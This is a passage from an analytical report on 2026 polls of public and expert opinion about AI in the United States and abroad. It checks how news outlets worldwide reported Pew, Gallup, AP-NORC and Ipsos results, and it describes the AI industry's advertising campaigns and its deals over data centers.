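All five surveys in Roser's comparison found more negative than positive views. The outlets were right about the direction of public opinion but described its strength in terms the data didn't support.

### Pew's comparison of AI experts and the public

Axios, TechRadar and TechSpot did not use Pew's 2024 surveys of AI experts and the public in their August coverage, though reporters could have used them as evidence of a gap between people who work on AI and everyone else. The Next Web cited the results, which Pew released in April 2025, when it covered Pew's June 2026 report. To find the experts, Pew listed authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, then emailed them to confirm that their work involved AI.

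| Question, 2024 | AI experts (%) | Public (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More excited than concerned | 47 | 11 |
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76 | 24 |
| Expect AI to harm them personally | 15 | 43 |
| Expect a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73 | 23 |
| Expect fewer jobs | 39 | 64 |
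| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57 | 55 |
| Have little or no confidence in government regulation of AI | 53 | 62 |

The gap in enthusiasm between the experts and the public, 36 points on excitement and 52 points on personal benefit, is far too large for sampling error to explain. Even so, the experts were less united than "industry enthusiasm" suggests. Slightly more than half of them did not choose "more excited than concerned". Fifteen percent were more concerned, and nearly all of the remaining 38% or so must have felt both equally. The share of the public who chose that answer in 2024 was also 38%, so the two groups differed in which way the rest leaned.

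However, this survey is no substitute for one of executives. A conference author may be a university researcher with no shares in an AI company and no say over its products. Executives might well be more enthusiastic than these experts, since they have more to gain, but Pew has no data on that. Executives' public statements are also a different kind of evidence from survey answers, because executives know that investors and customers will read them.

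The expert results are also old. Pew surveyed the experts between August and October 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then, which may have made the experts more excited or more worried. Comparing their 39% on jobs with the public's 71% from 2026 doesn't show that the gap grew from 25 points to 32, because nobody knows what the experts would have answered in 2026.

Pew did not weight the expert results because there are no reliable figures on who works in AI. The experts who replied were mostly men, and men were more positive than women among both the experts and the public. Among the experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned. The overall figure was 47%, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts who replied were men. If there had been equal numbers of men and women, and each group had held the same opinions, about 42% of the experts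 would have been more excited, still almost four times the public's 11%.

Experts were more optimistic than the public among both men and women, but the gap was much larger among men. Sixty-three percent of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men in the public, a gap of 41 points. For women, the figures were 36% and 12%, a gap of 24 points. The experts' greater optimism may reflect their expertise or whatever led them to acquire it.

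Whether experts or the public were more optimistic about jobs also depended on the occupation. About three-quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers. For truck drivers, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. Pew Research Center found that the public was more likely than experts to think AI would reduce jobs for musicians, teachers and doctors. The two groups therefore disagreed partly about which jobs AI will affect. The experts may have been thinking about self-driving vehicles, while many other people were thinking about chatbots.

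Experts and the public differed little on whether to trust the people in charge, the subject that TechRadar and Tangermann cared about most. Majorities of both groups lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and majorities worried more that regulation would be too weak than too strict. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that people's lack of confidence in both companies and government was "one area where the experts and the public do agree".

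The experts' confidence in companies varied with where they worked. Among those at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, almost the same as the public's 59%. Among those at private companies, the share was lower but still 39%. This comparison is the closest Pew has come to measuring the gap in trust that the August coverage described. The gap of about 20 points separates experts in business from academics in their own field as much as from the public.

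## Coverage outside the United States

Most foreign outlets that covered Pew's August finding treated it as news about Americans and repeated the numbers. The main exception was Stan's article for The Next Web, a technology site with roots in Amsterdam, which compared the American figures with a European survey and concluded that Europeans felt the same way.

### Reports that passed the numbers on

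ThePrint's *Young Americans see more risk than reward in AI* (2026), published in New Delhi on August 19, gave the main percentages correctly. Its headline refers to risk and reward, but Pew asked about concern and excitement. The headline better fits Pew's June report, which the article also cited and in which far more young adults expected AI to harm society than to help it. ThePrint mistook that report's month of publication for the date of the survey. The article did not report what young Indians think, and its only Indian material was a link to a story about Goldman Sachs's view that India was less exposed to AI job risks than other countries.

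Several Chinese outlets got the story from Bloomberg, which covered Pew's release on August 19. That evening the technology site IT Home ran *最看好AI的人成了最怀疑AI的人，美国年轻人担心技术进步引发失业* (2026), whose headline says that the people most optimistic about AI had become the most skeptical. Under-30s were the most excited age group in 2021, but in 2026 people over 65 were at least as skeptical as they were.

A day later the news site Guancha published *首次过半：美国年轻人日益警惕AI，担忧大规模失业* (2026), which described young Americans as worried about "mass unemployment". Pew had asked only whether there would be fewer jobs in 20 years. Both sites also described the respondents as America's youngest workers, although Pew's under-30s include students and people without jobs.

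DoNews' *美国30岁以下劳动者AI担忧首超半数* (2026), a news flash labeled as AI-generated, reported that 52% of under-30s felt negatively about AI. That figure is for all adults, and Retail Customer Experience made the same mistake in the United States.

The fullest Chinese account came from the financial news service Cailian Press, in *美国年轻人对AI态度大转弯* (2026) ("Young Americans' attitude to AI takes a sharp turn"). It reproduced Pew's charts and accurately reported the results by age, but called 52% the highest level since the survey began without mentioning that Pew had found the same figure in 2023. The article, which discussed only the United States, also gave some context on hiring, including signs that entry-level recruitment had slowed, and warned that AI's effect was still hard to measure.

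### The Next Web's comparison with Europe

"Europe is not a calmer picture, it is the same one," Stan wrote. She cited a European Commission survey of 18 member states from that spring, in which fear of losing work to AI was highest among younger, lower-income and less-educated people.

She was almost certainly referring to questions the Commission added to its regular consumer surveys in March 2026. The Commission proposed the questions to member states, which may be why only 18 of the 27 took part. Interviewing for that month's surveys ran from March 1 to 24, according to MTA's *European Commission Economic Sentiment Indicator March 2026* (2026). The Commission published the results on April 20 in *European Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), a technical paper on how Europeans think AI affects their productivity, the quality of their work and their job security.

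Stan left out an important result. Politis' *AI Use Grows in Cyprus, 57% of Consumers on Board* reported that 60% of respondents across the EU were not afraid of losing their job because of AI. In Cyprus, 89% were not afraid. A group can be the most fearful in a survey even if most of its members are not afraid, so a ranking by age, income and education doesn't show that young Europeans feel as young Americans do.

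The answers can't be compared with those to Pew's concerned-or-excited question, because the Commission asked people about their own jobs, while Pew asked how they felt about AI in daily life. Someone might feel secure at work and still dislike what chatbots are doing to their children's homework. Pew's jobs question is a little closer, but there Pew asked for a forecast for a whole country over 20 years. Stan thought the American result was notable because young people had changed their minds, but a single round of questions in March can't show whether young Europeans had too.

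The Annenberg center's spring question about losing one's own job or hours to AI is a better American comparison, and its interviews overlapped with the Commission's. Young Americans were less worried about this than those aged 30 to 49, the opposite of the European pattern Stan described.

She also wrote that "the same people are the heaviest users" of AI, and noted that students reported saving nine hours a month with it, more than any other group. Her claim about heavy users is probably right about age but not about education. Politis reported that AI use was more common among younger people, the better educated and those with jobs, while fear was greatest among the less educated. Many of the Europeans most afraid of AI may therefore hardly use it.

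Stan then saw a hint in Pew's data that AI favors workers who are already established, and Cailian Press drew a similar conclusion. But Pew's release doesn't break down results by job or experience. The only support for the idea is the fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64. There was no such fall among those aged 30 to 49, many of whom are well into their careers.

### What other European surveys found

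Other surveys weaken the claim of "the same picture." CESSDA, a consortium of European social science data archives, described one in which roughly 38% to 47% of respondents thought AI put jobs in their field at risk. Younger people felt slightly less at risk than older ones, and people with higher education were among the most likely to see a threat, at 47%. Both results conflict with the Commission's, perhaps because a threat to one's field differs from a threat to one's own job. An experienced accountant, for example, may expect the profession to shrink but still expect to keep working in it.

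Europeans' answers are closer to Americans' when pollsters ask about jobs in general. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* cites a survey by Eurobarometer, the EU's polling program, in which 66% thought AI could remove more jobs than it creates. This is close to the 71% of Americans who told Pew they expected fewer jobs, although the questions were worded differently and only Pew's specified a 20-year period.

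Europeans also look less hostile to AI when asked about its effect on society. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, reported on a nine-country survey by the organization Mandate. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. When asked about AI's merits, between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. Dessewffy wrote that Europe "has not decided". He also found that hostility to AI on the political left was more an American and British phenomenon than a European one.

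The European Central Bank surveyed eurozone workers in June. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*, 56% of those who used AI at work said they got more done with it, and 47% said the quality of their work was better, but worries about job security persisted. This finding is more useful than a single figure for concern because it shows that people who benefit from AI at work may still worry about their jobs.

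### Pew's survey of 37 countries

On September 17, Pew published a much better source for comparing Americans with people elsewhere. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) presents the results of a survey in 37 countries. Pew asked the same two questions as in its August release, with the jobs question referring to each respondent's own country.

The table compares the American answers with the 37-country medians given in TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Each median is the figure for the middle country when all 37 are ranked from lowest to highest, so a small country counts as much as a large one. The medians for a question don't add up to 100 because each can come from a different country.

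| Answer | United States (%) | 37-country median (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer jobs | 71 | 46 |
| Not much difference | 10 | 13 |
| More jobs | 5 | 9 |
| Not sure | 14 | 25 |
| More concerned than excited | 52 | 37 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 37 | 41 |

Americans were the third most likely to expect fewer jobs, behind South Koreans and Australians, both at 76%. "Fewer jobs" was the most common answer in 34 countries. The exceptions were Thailand and the Philippines, where more people were unsure, and Nigeria, where people were about evenly divided between expecting more jobs (27%) and fewer (26%).

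The headline on TechSpot's article is too strong. If the median is 46%, then in at least 19 of the 37 countries fewer than half of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Euronews' *Fear of AI job losses now outweighs hope of new jobs* (2026), which the broadcaster also published in German, French and several other languages, suggests with the word "now" that hope used to be ahead. But Pew had asked the jobs question before only in the United States, and even there far more people expected job losses than job gains in 2024.

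Part of the gap between Americans and people in other countries comes from "not sure" answers. Among Americans who gave a definite answer, 83% expected fewer jobs. The same calculation using the medians gives about 68%, which suggests that the gap shrinks from 25 points to about 15. This estimate is rough because the medians come from different countries. TechSpot reported a similar effect within many middle-income countries, where wealthier and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less-educated people were more often unsure. It guessed that people in richer countries were more pessimistic because they expected AI to take mostly white-collar jobs. That is plausible, but differences in how much people have heard about AI could produce the same pattern.

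More people thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than thought it would narrow it, and this view was also more common in richer countries.

Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. In the United States, 52% were mainly concerned, 15 points above the median. Pew surveys Americans mostly online and people in many other countries by telephone or face to face. This difference can change answers slightly, but it is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap.

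South Korea is a good reason to treat expectations about jobs and concern about AI as separate questions. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found a year earlier that only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share among the 25 countries surveyed. Unless opinion there changed enormously in a year, many South Koreans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but are not mainly concerned about it. American reporters who explained the 52% by pointing to the 71% assumed a connection that may be much weaker in some countries than in others.

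### Whether young Americans are unusual

Young Americans' concerns about AI and jobs look fairly typical for their age group in rich countries. TechSpot reported that adults aged 18 to 34 were the age group most worried about AI job losses in a number of countries. The share of Americans under 30 who expect fewer jobs is high, at 73%, but the share among all adults is higher in both South Korea and Australia.

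Americans under 30 are unusually concerned compared with adults of all ages elsewhere. At 55%, they are 18 points above the 37-country median, and even the low end of their margin of error is 13 points above it. Most of this gap has little to do with being young, since US adults overall are also far above the median and under-30s are only 3 points above them. Mandate's survey is consistent with this, as is a June 2026 poll covered in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. In that poll, Americans and Canadians were the most negative about whether AI would make society better.

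The age pattern may be more distinctive. In 2025, Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI. This was true of the United States at the time, but a year later its youngest and oldest adults were about equally likely to be mainly concerned. Americans' concern has grown, and Lippert and her co-authors reported rising concern in some other countries too.

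### Executives in the foreign coverage

The contrast between a cheerful industry and a worried public was much less prominent abroad. ThePrint's story didn't mention executives, and Stan focused more on the difference between young workers and established ones. Cailian Press described executives as increasingly open about using AI to automate work and cut labor costs, which made them a reason for fears about jobs, whereas TechRadar had shown them trying to calm those fears.

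On August 15, three days before Pew's release, Internet Info Agency's *Survey* (2026) summarized the CNBC poll for an English-language Chinese site, which listed it under motoring. The summary gave the distrust figures for Alex Karp and Satya Nadella but included no comparison with China.

Dessewffy came closest to a European version of the contrast. The "prophets" in his title include Elon Musk, who has predicted that work will become optional within five to ten years. But Dessewffy thought the gap that mattered was between the public and the institutions that should be regulating AI. He argued that people in the countries surveyed used the technology, saw its benefits and wanted rules, but that governments had yet to act. He also warned the European left against importing an American-style culture war over AI.

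TechSpot returned to the American version in its September story, which mentioned "AI luminaries" who were angry that the public didn't share their excitement. It also cited a survey by the consulting firm Mercer in which 99% of executives expected AI to lead to job cuts within two years. These were business executives in general, not the heads of AI companies, and expecting some cuts is a weaker claim than expecting fewer jobs nationwide. Still, they seem closer to the public than to Bezos or Zuckerberg on whether AI will reduce the number of jobs.

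## Polls and company statements from September to December 2026

Several American polls published in the fall of 2026 all found most people uneasy about AI. None repeated Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or excited, so they can't show whether concern kept rising after June. The annual survey by Gallup and Bentley University is a better check on Pew's trend, although it is slightly older than Pew's survey.

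### What Gallup found about young adults

Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults from its randomly recruited panel between May 4 and 11, six weeks before Pew began its survey. Semafor reported the main results on July 29. Roser included the Gallup survey in his November comparison, although it measured opinion in the spring.

Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. In 2026, 39% of adults chose more harm, 9% chose more good and 52% chose equal amounts. The table compares the "more harm" answers from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) with the "more concerned" answers reported by McClain and Park. A dash marks a figure that is not in Gallup's article.

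| Year | Pew, all adults: more concerned (%) | Gallup, all adults: more harm (%) | Pew, 18–29: more concerned (%) | Gallup, 18–29: more harm (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 52 | 40 | 42 | 30 |
| 2024 | 51 | — | 39 | 27 |
| 2025 | 50 | 31 | 47 | 36 |
| 2026 | 52 | 39 | 55 | 47 |

Among adults under 30, the two series follow nearly the same pattern. Both fall by 3 points in 2024 and then rise, by 16 points in Pew's surveys and 20 in Gallup's. The two organizations used separate panels and different questions, so the pattern is very unlikely to be due to sampling error in Pew's June survey. Gallup's 11-point rise in the last year is also hard to attribute to chance. Even if the margin of error for under-30s were 7 points in each year, the margin for the change would be just under 10.

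The figures for all adults are much less alike. Gallup described 2026 as a reversal after two years of improving attitudes, whereas Pew's total has barely changed since 2023. But on Gallup's harm question, young adults' attitudes improved only in 2024, and by 2025 a larger share of them answered "more harm" than in 2023. If under-30s are about a fifth of all adults, the share among older adults must have fallen from about 43% in 2023 to 30% in 2025, then risen to about 37% in 2026. The same calculation with Pew's figures gives 55%, 51% and 51%. Older Americans apparently became less negative about AI by 2025 in both surveys, but far more so in Gallup's.

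The wording probably explains much of this difference. Gallup asks for a judgment about what AI does, and Pew asks how its growing use makes people feel. A retiree who finds a chatbot good at explaining insurance letters might move from "more harm" to "equal amounts" and still be more concerned than excited. Timing may also matter, because Gallup's series began in May 2023, while concern was jumping in Pew's surveys, and a series that starts near a high point has more room to fall.

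The rest of Gallup's questionnaire is mostly about business, so another possible explanation is that respondents judged AI partly by how they feel about companies. The share of Americans who see business as a positive force in people's lives rose from 55% in 2022 to 65% in 2025, then slipped to 61%. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly followed a similar path, and Gallup (2025) titled a chapter "Trust in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Grows, but Doubts Linger". That trust was about 21% in 2023 (based on the 79% who lacked it in Bentley University's *Business in Society Report*), 31% in 2025 and 27% in 2026.

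This parallel gives some support to Dario Amodei's August argument that distrust of AI is part of a wider distrust. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) also gives it some support, reporting that the share of respondents who don't trust the federal government to act in society's interest rose from 69% to 74%. But a few annual readings that move together are weak evidence of a cause.

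Gallup's results conflict with Pew's in one place. Negative views rose in every age group in Gallup's 2026 survey, but concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 52% to 47% in Pew's. The age groups don't match exactly and the questions differ. Still, nobody has a good explanation for the fall in Pew's survey, and Gallup's result is a reason not to conclude much from it.

### Jobs and trust in the same survey

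Gallup found that 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Pew's figure for the next 20 years was 71%. Much of the difference may come from Pew's "not sure" option. The answers that Bentley-Gallup published in 2023 (75% fewer jobs, 19% no effect, 6% more) add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents had no such option. Excluding unsure respondents raises Pew's figure to 83%.

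In Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a single year. Pew measured 61% in 2024 and 73% in 2026 but had no reading in between, so Gallup's result suggests that most of the increase came in the second of those two years. That year began around the time of Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs, but the share also rose by 9 points among people aged 45 to 59, to whom the warning applies less.

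Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell most among people under 30. The share with at least some trust dropped from 30% to 20%, and the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%. Gallup's result is the closest thing to a random-sample check on CNBC's August poll, in which most young adults distrusted each of nine industry figures. It is only a loose check because Gallup asked about all businesses, which would include supermarkets that use AI to order stock as well as AI developers such as OpenAI.

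Marco Marabelli, a professor at Bentley, attributed young people's distrust to fear that companies will use AI instead of people, and to concern about the electricity and water that data centers consume. Both reasons are plausible, but he gave no survey figures on how common either is.

Disappointment with the technology looks like a weaker explanation. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 points for financial advice and 5 points for medical advice. Most people still rated AI below humans on the tasks Gallup listed, but opinion of its abilities was improving without a similar improvement in opinion of its effects. People who think AI is getting better at a job may well worry about it more for that reason.

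### Polls taken after August

A polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. NORC recruits its panel at random, and the margin of error was 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

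These numbers don't suggest that unease about the pace of AI had grown since the spring. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, or 75% excluding those who were unsure, and YouGov got 71% in May. AP-NORC's 64% is best compared with the 75% and the 71%, because the three answers in its poll add up to 99%, so almost nobody was recorded as unsure. The questions weren't identical, so the lower figure isn't good evidence of a decline either.

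*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press's own story, reported that people under 30 expressed more concern than people 60 and over, but gave no percentages. In Pew's February survey, answers about AI's pace had hardly varied by age. Young people's views may have changed since then, or the difference may come from question wording or chance.

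About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. The ranking of these goals is more informative than the percentages, because respondents rated each goal separately without having to choose between them, and few people would call protecting workers unimportant.

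The people Ortutay and Sanders interviewed gave different reasons for unease. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about job losses, including his own. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, worried that AI would make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but wasn't bothered by how fast it was developing.

Thirty-nine percent of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Only about half of those who identified with a party thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI. Thirty-one percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 67% disapproved.

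A September Quinnipiac poll asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser added these together and wrote that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading, but the 38% is more striking, because the question asked only about what AI "could potentially" do, and someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might still choose "somewhat concerned".

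Ipsos (2026) conducted its October survey for ABC News and The Washington Post. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) quoted the results: 57% considered AI bad for society and 42% considered it good. That leaves 1%, so the survey evidently offered no middle option. In both Pew's and Gallup's surveys, 9% chose the favorable answer. The much higher share in the Ipsos survey is further evidence that many people in the middle lean toward a favorable view of AI when they have to choose.

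In August, the Post's headline claimed that young Americans "really hate" AI. In its own poll two months later, 42% of adults called AI good for society, so the country is more divided than many of the August headlines suggested. The poll covered adults of all ages and doesn't settle how young people feel. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) stayed close to respondents' answers.

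### More results from Pew's June interviews

Pew continued to publish results from the survey behind its August release. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026), released on October 29, uses responses from the same 3,488 people, collected in the same week in June. Forty-seven percent expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, and 10% expected AI to improve it. Respondents were divided on whether AI would improve patients' health. They were generally open to AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis, as long as a person reviewed its work.

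This shows that a public with many concerns about AI will still accept it for particular jobs under supervision, but it doesn't confirm the August trend. If the people sampled in June happened to be unusually worried, every report based on that sample would have the same error. The American figures in Lippert's 37-country report, 52% and 71%, are the ones Pew published in August, so they shouldn't count as a second finding.

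Pew's September 16 release used the same June sample as the August release, but broke the answers down by party. Roser cites its finding that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. The release's title said that Democrats were "now" more worried than Republicans, which implies a change.

The direction of the change fits the distrust explanation, because confidence in AI companies had fallen among Democrats and risen among Republicans between 2024 and February 2026. But politics could have caused both shifts. Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and people often form their view of an issue based on whether they already like or dislike the politicians who support it.

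### How the industry responded

No AI company, trade group or executive is known to have replied publicly to Pew's August finding by name, although a passing remark in an interview would be easy to miss. The finding can't have much surprised companies that were already trying to repair their reputations. On July 27, three weeks before Pew's release, *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly* (Wilkins, 2026) described new advertising campaigns by AI companies hoping to win back the public.

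A Ukrainian technology site made the most direct link between Pew's figures and company behavior. On August 21, its article *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей* ("AI can't win people's affection"; Сизов, 2026) cited Pew's 52% figure alongside a Wall Street Journal report on data centers. The Journal reported that technology companies facing local opposition had agreed to softer terms, offering job guarantees, investment in clean water and other benefits. In one Louisiana parish, where Meta is building a large data center, the benefits included $50,000 bonuses for teachers.

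The bonuses were apparently more than a promise, since the Journal's headline described teachers as getting them. The job guarantees and water investments were offers, and their value depends on terms such as how many jobs a company guarantees and for how long. The companies were also negotiating with communities that could block a project. Most people who answered Pew's survey have no such leverage, and a job guarantee in Louisiana doesn't help a graduate looking for office work in Chicago.

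Sizov also cited an Axios report that the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee had sent leading AI companies a memo warning that data centers were hurting the party's chances in key Ohio elections. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a group called Build American AI was starting a pro-data-center advertising campaign in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. There is no evidence that the memo prompted the campaign, and such campaigns take time to prepare, but the timing suggests a possible link.

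Wilkins (2026) reported in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* that the group's backers included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) with $100 million in resources, was reportedly paying for the advertisements. The campaign cost "millions of dollars", but the group did not disclose an exact figure.

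Build American AI warned that driving investment away would deprive Americans of "good-paying jobs". The group was arguing for building data centers, and in its reported statement it did not commit to creating a particular number of jobs. It also spoke of "the loudest and most extreme voices", a poor description of the 61% of adults who opposed a new data center in their area in Annenberg's summer survey. Wilkins exaggerated when he wrote that the group had called the opposition a "psy-op", since nothing he quoted from its statement went that far.

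In October, about two-thirds of Americans told Ipsos that they opposed building new data centers in the country, and a larger share opposed building them in their own communities. The poll doesn't show that the advertisements failed, because they ran in a few states and a national poll could easily miss a change in opinion there.

Some executives were closer to the public on the speed of development than the August coverage suggested. Ortutay and Sanders reported that leaders of companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while Trump resisted because he feared that China would gain an advantage. The 64% who thought AI was developing too fast would presumably welcome a slowdown. But the executives were not necessarily responding to public opinion. Amodei had endorsed slowing the most advanced models in his August post, before Pew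 published its figures.
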